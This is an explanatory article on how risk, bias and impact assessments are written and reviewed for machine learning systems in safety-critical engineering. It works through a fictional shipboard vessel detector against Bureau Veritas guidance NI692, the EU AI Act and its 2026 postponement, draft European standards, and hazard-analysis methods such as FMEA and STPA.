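# Risk, Bias and Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Systems in Safety-Critical Engineering

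## What do risk, bias and impact assessments of a machine learning system contain?

Risk, bias and impact assessments of a machine learning system are written analyses of the harm the system can cause, the conditions or people it handles systematically worse than others, and the effects of its use on individuals, society and the environment. A machine learning (ML) system consists of a model fitted to data, which determines the system's behaviour, and the sensors, software and interface around that model. Companies prepare the assessments before such a system is used on a ship, in a car or on a factory floor, and a reviewer then judges them. The reviewer may be a regulator, an independent assessor or a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to check products against EU law. At sea, the reviewer is often a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships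 and offshore units and checks compliance.

Two further documents belong with the assessments. One describes the mitigation layers, which are the technical and human measures that prevent a hazard, detect it or limit the harm. The other states when the company will redo the assessments. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), guidance note NI692 from the French classification society Bureau Veritas, lists the three assessments and these two documents as separate items.

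Risk, impact and bias assessments have different origins. Risk assessment developed in safety engineering. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) trace its use to nuclear power plants, the transport of hazardous materials, civil aviation and civil engineering. They trace algorithmic impact assessment to older studies of how a planned project would affect a community or its environment. European data protection law added a related document, the data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation describes how it processes personal data and assesses the risks to the people concerned. Bias assessment comes mostly from research on algorithmic fairness, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

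There is a fair argument for asking a company for both a software risk assessment and an algorithmic impact assessment, because each type has had gaps. Software risk assessments mostly covered risks to the developer. Of the twelve risks in a 1995 taxonomy that Tan and colleagues examined, only one, safety, concerned users, society or the environment, and in a 1996 list of 64 risks only two concerned users. Algorithmic impact assessments did cover effects on people other than the developer, but many dealt mainly with discrimination or failed to connect harms to particular design decisions, so an engineer who read one would not know what to change.

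### How a learned system differs from a programmed one

In conventional safety software, engineers start from the dangerous situations, derive requirements that control them, and break those requirements down in steps until they reach code, so a reviewer can trace the code back to the dangers. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) explains that this fails for a learned algorithm because its behaviour comes from its training data, and nothing ties that behaviour to a requirement about a dangerous state. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety methods that rely on design documents or code therefore suit such components badly.

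The dataset of a machine learning system contains part of its specification. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a "learned specification derived from data", so a system can misbehave even when its code is correct. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, therefore have developers write requirements for the data. One of their sample requirements, for an object detector on a vehicle, excludes images taken from a very high or very low viewpoint. Another, for a vehicle that drives at all hours, calls for samples in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under street lamps. As a warning, they cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%), although hospitals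 would use it for women too.

A reviewer would probably notice if a requirements document for ordinary software left out night operation. The same omission is harder to see in a dataset, because the reviewer sees only a large number of daytime images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives this gap as an example of an incomplete dataset, in which the intended operating conditions include night but the data contain no night images.

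Machine learning models also differ from conventional programs in how they fail. A program that divides by zero or loses its connection to a sensor usually produces an error message, but a model that overlooks a boat produces a picture with no box around the boat, which is also its correct output for empty water. Bureau Veritas calls this a silent failure, meaning that the model fails without errors, alerts or detectable anomalies.

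In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a pre-trained pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. For any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, the detector had to report a confidence (the score that the model attaches to its own output) above 0.8 in at least 90% of the video frames. The detector was 99% reliable in 100 ordinary scenes. In 100 difficult scenes, with rain, fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians, it failed the requirement in 31, and the system gave no internal sign of trouble in any of those 31. The researchers built the scenes around known weaknesses, so the 31% is not an estimate of the failure rate on real roads. The failures also varied in severity. In one, confidence dipped for three frames while a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian. In another, the car turned towards a low sun and the detector completely lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames.

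Conventional software can be opaque too. The IET concedes that engineers can exhaustively verify only fairly simple programs, and a fault in ordinary code can go unnoticed for years. Conventional and learned software differ most clearly after a failure. An engineer who finds an error in code can usually identify the faulty line and correct it. The model that overlooked the boat has no such line, and the remedy is to retrain it on more data, which may also change its answers on every other picture.

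### An illustrative vessel detector

Bureau Veritas' introductory web page *Maritime Machine Learning Systems* lists object identification by camera among the current shipboard uses of machine learning. According to the page, the typical weakness is that a vision system trained only on images from ideal weather may do poorly in fog, in storms or at night. The system described next is a fictional example modelled on the sample entries in NI692.

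A ship carries a forward-facing camera. A neural network, a model made of layers of adjustable numerical weights, draws a box around each vessel in view, and the software warns the officer on watch when a vessel lies ahead. The system does not steer the ship. Its provider had 50,000 labelled images, in which people had marked every vessel. Most were taken in daylight, and few show small vessels such as fishing boats and yachts. The provider held back 5,000 images for testing and trained the model on the rest.

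The daylight problem comes from the note, which describes a sample dataset of 50,000 images taken mostly in daylight and remarks that this might affect accuracy at night. The shortage of small vessels comes from a different sample dataset in the note, made up of ship tracks from the Automatic Identification System, the radio transponders by which ships report their positions. The 5,000 test images are an addition. The note describes its sample images as remote-sensing images, which satellites and aircraft take from above, but the sample system in service receives pictures from cameras on a ship. That dataset would fail the viewpoint requirement of Hawkins and colleagues. The invented detector avoids this problem because its images come from cameras mounted at the height of a ship's bridge.

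### The terms that the documents share

The *provider* is the organisation that develops the ML system and makes it available, here a software company. The *deployer* adapts, operates and supervises it, here the shipping company. One organisation can be both. In the Bureau Veritas scheme, the provider evaluates the model and gives the results to the deployer. The deployer tests the system on real data from its own operations, sets the limits within which the system may run, and reports incidents back to the provider. Several of these steps need an *acceptance criterion*, a score or limit, set and justified in advance, that a test result must meet. One criterion in the note's sample evaluation report is an accuracy of at least 0.90.

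A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it more briefly as a "potential source of harm", and the IET adopts that definition. For the detector, the central hazard is a screen that shows clear water where there is a boat. Whether a collision follows depends on the courses of the two vessels, their speed, and whether the radar or the officer detects the boat. *Risk* combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains with the mitigation layers in place.

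People in AI often use these terms interchangeably, which Khlaaf (2023) criticises in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She also distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is a systematic method for finding, evaluating and reporting a system's risks. It is one component of risk management, the continuous process by which an organisation deals with all its risks. A certificate for a company's management process is therefore not evidence that anyone has analysed this particular detector.

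Khlaaf also insists that safety means preventing harm to the system's surroundings, which is different from the system working as its makers intended. NI692 is weak on this point because its glossary defines safety as the system's ability to safeguard information, data, functions and its own integrity. That definition leaves out the people around the system, such as those on another boat.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the system is designed to operate safely. Khlaaf's argument for writing it down is that without such a boundary the possible applications, and with them the risks, become too many to assess. The sample ODD in NI692 includes visibility above two nautical miles, data from at least 90% of sensor coverage, and no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles. Around the ODD, Bureau Veritas arranges four operating states:

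- In the *normal* state the detector works within its ODD and without faults.
- In the *degraded* state something impairs it, such as heavy rain on the lens, but operation can continue without immediate risk.
- In the *fall-back* state a serious failure or severe weather has taken it out of its permitted range, and mitigation layers bring it to a condition of minimum risk, for instance by handing the whole lookout back to the crew.
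- In the *contingency* state those layers have failed as well, and emergency procedures apply.

Comparing the ODD with the data is one of the most useful checks a reviewer can make at this stage. The note's sample system may operate by day and by night, but most of its sample images were taken in daylight. This causes *coverage bias*, a systematic error that arises because some operating conditions are too rare in the data. *Unfair bias*, by contrast, is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people that disadvantages some of them. Either kind can go unnoticed in an average, so assessors look at *slices*, subsets of the data that share a condition, such as small vessels at night.

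A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition comes from a British defence standard quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* glossary entry. None of the documents listed in NI692 is a safety case. The note collects the evidence and leaves the overall argument to the company or the reviewer.

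### What the Bureau Veritas note asks for

Classification societies write their own technical rules for ships and survey ships in service against them. They also inspect ships and issue certificates on behalf of the states whose flags the ships fly (International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), *Classification Societies in a Nutshell*, 2022). A class certificate is not a warranty that a ship is safe, fit for its purpose or seaworthy, according to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022).

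Bureau Veritas lists 18 documents, in six groups, for assessing an ML system. Items 1 to 4 describe the operation: the operational context, the functions that depend on the ML system, the degree of automation and human oversight, and the roles of everyone involved. Items 5 to 9 cover risk management. Items 10 and 11 cover data collection and preprocessing, items 12 and 13 the design and evaluation of the model, items 14 to 16 the validation, technical environment and implementation of the whole system, and items 17 and 18 monitoring and maintenance. The table gives the fields of the risk management group.

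| No. | Document | One entry for each | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Risk assessment | risk | hazards; causes; consequences; mitigation layers; severity, if possible |
| 6 | Mitigation layers | layer | objectives; justification; implementation steps; responsible roles; resources |
| 7 | Bias assessment | identified bias | detection metrics and methods, with their justification; the bias; causes; consequences; mitigation layers; parties notified |
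| 8 | Impact assessment | intended use or foreseeable misuse | impacts; causes; consequences; mitigation layers; severity, if possible |
| 9 | Reassessment | assessment (risk, bias, impact) | frequency; triggers |

Three of the five documents, the risk, bias and impact assessments, cover causes, consequences and mitigation layers, so the same defect can appear in all three. For example, the detector's shortage of night images is a cause in the risk assessment, where the hazard is the boat missing from the screen. In the bias assessment, the shortage is the finding, and the company has to explain which measurement revealed it and why that measurement was the right one. In the impact assessment, the entry starts from a use, such as night passages through fishing grounds, or a misuse, such as an officer leaving the lookout to the camera, and the consequences fall on fishing crews who never chose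 to rely on the detector. The repetition is tedious to write, but it gives a reviewer an easy check, because a defect that appears in only one of the three needs an explanation.

Risk combines likelihood and severity, but the note has no field for likelihood, and companies need to give severity only "if possible". A company can therefore fill in every field of item 5 without estimating how often anything will go wrong.

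### What the note leaves out

NI692 does not cover language models or symbolic AI, which works from rules that people write. It also excludes systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits. Bureau Veritas refers readers to separate rules, NR659, for cybersecurity, although in the note it also defines several kinds of attack and asks for some security testing of the model.

The exclusion that matters most for safety is the integration of an ML system into a larger system. Whether a ship collides depends on the display, the radar, the steering and the officer as much as on the neural network, and a detector that passes every test could still trigger an alarm so often that the crew mutes it. Hawkins and colleagues also confine their method to the ML component, but it starts from safety requirements that engineers have already derived from the hazards of the whole system. NI692's risk assessment covers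 affected subsystems, and its validation includes a test of compatibility with the broader system. But none of the 18 documents is a hazard analysis of the ship with the detector on board, so the shipping company has to obtain one elsewhere.

The note is also guidance, which Bureau Veritas presents as recommendations, using "should" almost throughout. Legal duties come from other texts. But if a company submits a system for assessment under the note, Bureau Veritas must agree to the acceptance criteria for the running system, and may question or reject them. In the note's own example, it may consider a maximum error rate of 0.3 insufficient.

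## Who requires these assessments, and from when?

Some laws require these assessments, and authorities can fine a company that breaks them or take its product off the market. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. Guidance such as NI692 has the least force, because it binds a shipping company only if the company agrees to it, for example in a contract with its classification society.

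In Europe the central law is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The part that matters for safety-critical engineering does not yet apply, and most of it can apply to ships only through other laws.

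### What the AI Act requires, and when

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and a system can qualify through either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and parts of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if one of those laws requires an outside body to assess a product, and the system is either that product or a safety component of it.

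The duties overlap heavily with the Bureau Veritas list. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life and examine its data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive personal data for this examination under strict conditions. The provider must also document the system, make human oversight possible, run a quality management system and monitor the system after sale. Some deployers of Annex III systems must also assess the impact on fundamental rights.

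These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Parliament and Council adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July.

Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is already on the market when its date arrives, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the date may go on selling identical units of the same type and model without further certification. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.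 For a machine learning system, it is hard to decide whether retraining counts as a significant design change, a question close to the Act's separate test of "substantial modification".

### What counts as a safety component

An AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The 2026 amendment narrows the first condition to cover only components whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

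Article 6(1b) narrows this exclusion considerably, because any AI system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

Suppose the provider of the vessel detector describes it as a convenience for the officer on watch. The intended purpose depends on all the provider's statements about the system. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes promotional and sales materials, instructions and technical documentation. A brochure that promises fewer collisions would therefore undermine the "convenience" label.

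Without such a brochure, the provider still has to deal with Article 6(1b). It could argue that the officer must keep a lookout anyway, so a ship whose detector misses a boat is no worse off than a ship with no detector. A reviewer could reply that people come to rely on a screen that is usually right, and that an officer may be slower to look outside when the screen shows no boats. The reviewer's argument seems stronger for a detector used every night, though that depends on how crews behave. There is little official guidance so far. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission had released draft guidelines on classification by June 2026. Legislators did not adopt the new definition until July.

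### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I has two sections, and the section that lists a product law determines whether the Act applies to the product directly.

Section A includes medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment and recreational craft. A provider in one of these sectors follows the product law's conformity assessment, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements. This assessment then also covers the AI Act's requirements. To reduce duplication, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties may be limited because the product law already protects people at least as well.

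Section B includes marine equipment, civil aviation, motor vehicles, railways and, since July 2026, machinery. Only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to these products: the classification rule, a framework for tests in real conditions, amendments to the sector laws and some provisions on review. None of them requires a company to write a risk assessment. The high-risk requirements apply to companies only when the Commission writes them into the sector's rules.

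The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It must do this by delegated act, a legal act that it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and Council. The requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, writes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a company that builds an AI safety component into a machine should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It cautions that the actual effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, so for up to eighteen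 months machines with AI will fall under its general safety requirements alone.

The arrangement for ships, aircraft and cars is looser. When the Commission next adopts technical rules under the laws covering them, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account", which is a weaker duty than reflecting them. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, and the amendment extended it to seven more articles of the EU's aviation regulation. It has no deadline, but according to the recitals, the sector laws are expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course".

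One of the examples in NI692 calls a ship system "high risk", but that label has no effect under the AI Act, which has its own test. Annex III does not cover the vessel detector, because it does not list ship navigation and its entry on critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities. Under Annex I, the relevant law is the Marine Equipment Directive, 2014/90/EU, which covers equipment, such as radar, that needs approval from the ship's flag state under international conventions. A camera system that a shipping company installs by choice may fall outside the directive. If it is covered, it falls under Section B of Annex I, where the directive is listed. Either way, no article of the AI Act requires the provider to write a risk, bias or impact assessment for the detector, and that will not change automatically on 2 August 2028.

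The result depends on the vessel as much as on the software. The same detector built into a 15-metre yacht could come under Section A, because EU law treats the yacht as a recreational craft. If the detector also met the other conditions of the classification rule, its provider would have all the duties from August 2028.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but does not set a number or a test method. It leaves these details to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards for AI. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

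That reference creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. Companies can still prove compliance in another way. An international standard does not have this effect by itself. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, whose goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires.

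The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By early December 2026 one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, which Article 17 of the Act governs. A provider can have an excellent quality system without anyone having tested its detector at night, so the standard changes less for a reviewer of the vessel detector than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it declares that "This standard changes everything".

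The standard most directly concerned with risk assessment, prEN 18228, is still a draft. It went to national standards bodies for comment, the enquiry stage, on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the deadline for public comment in Germany. The draft text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, so a provider that follows it must consider likelihood, which NI692 allows providers to leave out. The provider must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk and evaluate the overall residual risk, but the draft does not specify an acceptable level. Two providers of similar detectors could therefore follow the standard correctly, accept very different rates of missed boats, and both receive the presumption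 of conformity once the standard's reference is in the Official Journal.

The bias standard, prEN 18283, is no further along, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a draft edition of November 2026. Its scope includes bias that the provider and the deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". That wording seems to cover the detector's shortage of night images, provided that the specification mentions night operation. It also means that less counts as bias when the specification is vague. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, describes strong challenges in drafting AI standards in general, and discusses the standards' feasibility, legitimacy and effect on fundamental rights. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists standards for logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development.

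CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up the work. National members normally hold a formal vote on a standard after the enquiry. Under the measure, they skip that vote if the enquiry result is positive, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. As a safeguard, the Commission assesses every requested standard before the enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Outsiders still have trouble seeing how the work is done. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the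 Commission to improve transparency on 27 November 2026.

### Was the delay justified?

The European Union says it changed the dates because standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were not ready in time. It also says that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly and led member states to interpret the same duties differently.

A more specific reason applies to product manufacturers. Some laws in Section A let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may use that option only if harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system, from risk management to cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers none of these. If the duties had started on time, these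 manufacturers would have needed a notified body while the EU was still setting up the process for designating such bodies for AI.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. People who want stronger protection can object that the delay gives manufacturers another year to put a first unit on the market, after which identical units may stay outside the Act for as long as their design stays the same. For equipment with a service life of twenty years, that exemption matters more than the one-year delay.

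The new dates could also be too early. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the present dates as the latest possible start. The final law has only fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the duties will start even if the standards are not ready. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to legal effect. If prEN 18228 appears in March 2027 and moves equally fast, it will take effect around the start of July 2027. That would leave product manufacturers a tolerable thirteen months before the Annex I date, but everyone else would have a tight five months before the Annex III date.

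### Ships, aircraft, cars and medical devices

Shipping companies must assess risk even where the AI Act does not apply at sea. The International Safety Management Code, mandatory under the SOLAS convention on safety at sea, has long required a company to assess all identified risks to its ships, crew and the environment and to establish safeguards. A shipping company that installs the vessel detector should therefore include it in that assessment. The code has no separate rules for machine learning and does not require a bias assessment.

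The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for shipping, has been preparing a code for autonomous cargo ships. In June 2025, its Maritime Safety Committee agreed on a timetable for adopting a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The code concerns ships that operate with some independence from a crew on board, so it applies only marginally, if at all, to a detector that only warns an officer.

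Classification societies have moved faster, but their documents are not binding by themselves. In 2023 the Norwegian society DNV issued a recommended practice on the assurance of AI-enabled systems. The main output of following it is an assurance argument, much like a safety case. NI692 does not call for one, so a company could reasonably use the two together.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025. The proposal covers assurance of the learning process, human factors and an ethics-based assessment, and is meant to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. EASA is starting with systems that assist or team up with people and leaving more autonomous ones for later, possibly because pilots and air traffic controllers already work under extensive safety rules.

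Carmakers can follow ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing safety standards for vehicle electronics to AI, including the safety of datasets and monitoring in service. A car model must, however, have EU type approval before it can go on the EU market. For fully automated driving systems, a 2022 EU implementing regulation gives an illustrative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. None of the maritime documents described here gives a comparable figure for a ship.

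The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what a manufacturer of an AI-enabled device should submit, including a risk assessment, test results for subgroups of patients and, where appropriate, a plan for monitoring performance. Separate guidance covers plans for later changes to the model. FDA guidance is not binding, but the review is mandatory, so a manufacturer that leaves out the recommended evidence needs to offer something equally convincing.

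| Text | Assessments it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III | Risk; bias; fundamental rights impact, from some deployers; monitoring after sale | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex I, Section A | Risk; bias; monitoring after sale | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Risk; further AI requirements by delegated act | Yes, from 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
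| EU laws on marine equipment, aviation and vehicles | Those of each sector; the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account | Yes, but with no deadline for the AI requirements |
| International Safety Management Code | Risk, for the company's ships, crew and the environment | Yes |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Risk | Voluntary at first; mandatory version planned for 2032 |
| prEN 18228 and prEN 18283 | Risk; bias | No, both are drafts |
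| NI692 | Risk; bias; impact; reassessment | No |
| DNV recommended practice | Risk, within an assurance argument | No |
| EASA proposal of 2025 | Safety; data quality; ethics-based assessment | No, as a proposal |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Risk, including faults in datasets; monitoring in service | No |
| FDA draft guidance of 2025 | Risk; performance by patient subgroup; monitoring plan where appropriate | No, but FDA review is compulsory for many devices |

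## How is the risk assessment built?

A risk assessment works backwards from a harm to the parts of the system that could cause it. For the vessel detector, the harm is a collision that kills people on a fishing boat. The hazard is that a boat lies ahead and the software has not alerted the officer in time. Analysts derive a safety requirement for the detector from this hazard, then examine the detector's data, training and use for reasons it might not meet that requirement.

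### From a collision to a requirement on the model

In AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring ML components, Hawkins and colleagues derive a component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system. Engineers identify how the component's output could contribute to a hazard, then write a safety requirement for the component that names no ML technique or metric. In one example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position.

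Developers translate this into requirements they can test on a model. In the pedestrian example, the box the model draws may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. AMLAS always calls for performance requirements, such as detecting a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, such as doing so whatever the person's pose. The data requirements then follow from these.

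The vessel detector also needs a numerical requirement. Suppose the officer needs four minutes to check a warning and turn the ship, the ship travels at 15 knots, and fishing boats approach at up to 10 knots. The two vessels then close at up to 25 knots and cover about 1.7 nautical miles in four minutes. The detector must therefore warn of a vessel on a collision course before it comes within that distance.

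This figure already affects the choice of camera. With an image 3,840 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a boat three metres wide that approaches head-on from that distance fills about three pixels, too few for a model to recognise it as a boat, however much it is trained. A 15-degree lens raises the width to about 14 pixels but shows much less of the sea on either side. It also adds the data requirement that training images show boats at that size.

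The required success rate depends on how much risk the company will tolerate. If the ship meets 50 small vessels a year at night on a collision course, and the company accepts one missing or late warning a year, the detector must report at least 98% of them in time. A detector that meets the sample criterion in NI692, an accuracy of at least 0.90 over all images, could fail five times a year even if it did as well at night as by day. According to Hawkins and colleagues, companies can base such limits on the performance of an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users.

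A single performance figure is rarely enough. A detector that raised an alarm at every wave would easily reach a 98% detection rate, so it also needs a limit on false alarms. Errors also differ in their consequences. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. For the detector, mistaking a trawler for a yacht matters far less than missing the trawler.

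The requirement itself may be wrong, so AMLAS has developers check it by expert review or simulation. They could simulate a ship whose detector achieves exactly 98% at 1.7 nautical miles. If the simulated ship still has too many collisions, they need a stricter requirement.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts or functions of a system. For each one, analysts list the ways it can fail and trace the causes and effects of each failure.

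The sample functional analysis in NI692 divides a collision warning into recording an image, preprocessing it and detecting a target in it. Analysts can examine each function with guide words. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which analyses a driverless vehicle in a depot, uses four of them and arrives at eight hazards. For the function "detect a target", the same guide words suggest these failures:

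- *Loss of function*: the detector draws no boxes at all.
- *More than intended*: it draws boxes around wave crests.
- *Less than intended*: it marks a tanker but not the fishing boat beside it.
- *Intermittent*: the box flickers as the boat rises and falls in the swell.

Khlaaf argues that FMEA is the wrong tool for machine learning. Engineers use it for hardware parts that fail randomly at measurable rates, whereas software fails systematically because of how people designed it. Replacing a neural network that overlooks boats at night with an identical copy would not fix the problem, because the network has not worn out. Khlaaf also says that FMEA targets defects in components and misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

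*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) avoids part of this objection by analysing the development process instead of the finished model. Carmakers already use process FMEA to identify how each manufacturing step could go wrong. The ML version divides development into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it, and analyse feedback on it. A template lists failures for each step and known ways to prevent them.

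The detector's shortage of night images could begin in the first step, if the provider asked for "images of vessels" without specifying the time of day. Schmitt and colleagues recommend writing such conditions into the request and consulting people who know the operation. In the second step, the ships that carry the cameras might pass through fishing grounds only by day. The fourth step might not reveal the problem, because an automatic check of file structure would accept every daytime image.

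Analysts rate each failure for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. If they rate the incomplete data request 9, 6 and 7, its number is 378. This number can be misleading because a rare fatal failure can have the same priority as a fairly common nuisance. For example, ratings of 10, 2 and 3 give 60, and so do ratings of 3, 5 and 4. The occurrence rating is also a guess, since hardly anyone has statistics on how often a provider requests the wrong images.

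### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, starts from the idea that many accidents happen even though every component works as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarises its steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. They then look for unsafe control actions and write a constraint to prevent each one.

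*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with ML components, provides a checklist of six ways in which a control action can be unsafe. If the action is "warn the officer", the checklist leads to these results:

- *Absent*: a boat is on a collision course and no warning appears.
- *Incorrect*: the software warns of a boat where there is only a wave.
- *Mistimed*: the warning comes when the ship can no longer turn away.
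- *Wrong sequence*: the screen lists a distant tanker before a nearby yacht.
- *Prolonged*: the alarm for a boat that has already passed drowns out the next one.
- *Stopped early*: the warning disappears when a swell hides the boat, and the officer assumes that the danger is over.

The wrong sequence and the prolonged alarm could occur even if the neural network never missed a boat. Testing the model on more images would not reveal them, and an FMEA of the model alone would probably miss them too. A suitable constraint for the last item is that a warning must stay on the screen until the officer acknowledges it or the software confirms that the boat is clear.

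A drawback of STPA is that its results depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. The detector does not steer the ship, so one analyst might draw it as a controller that acts on the officer, while another might draw it as a sensor and treat the officer as the controller. The second analyst would look for unsafe actions by the officer, such as failing to turn because the screen is clear. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) warns that analysts' perspectives affect the diagram and thus the results, and recommends fixed steps for drawing the diagram.

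Plain STPA also largely leaves out how developers built the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which adds development steps to the diagram. Analysts find more hazards, causes and mitigations with DeepSTPA than with STPA, but it is more complex and takes longer. The additional findings are unsurprising, since the expanded diagram has more control actions to examine.

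### Checklists and the tables in NI692

The quickest way to find hazards is to go through an existing list. Appendix 2 of NI692 contains 27 sample entries on data, model development and operation, and human factors. Each entry gives a hazard, its causes, its consequences and mitigation layers. The list is useful to a ship safety engineer who has never heard of data leakage, the overlap between training and test data that makes a model look better than it is. It also includes unrepresentative data, which is a problem for the detector.

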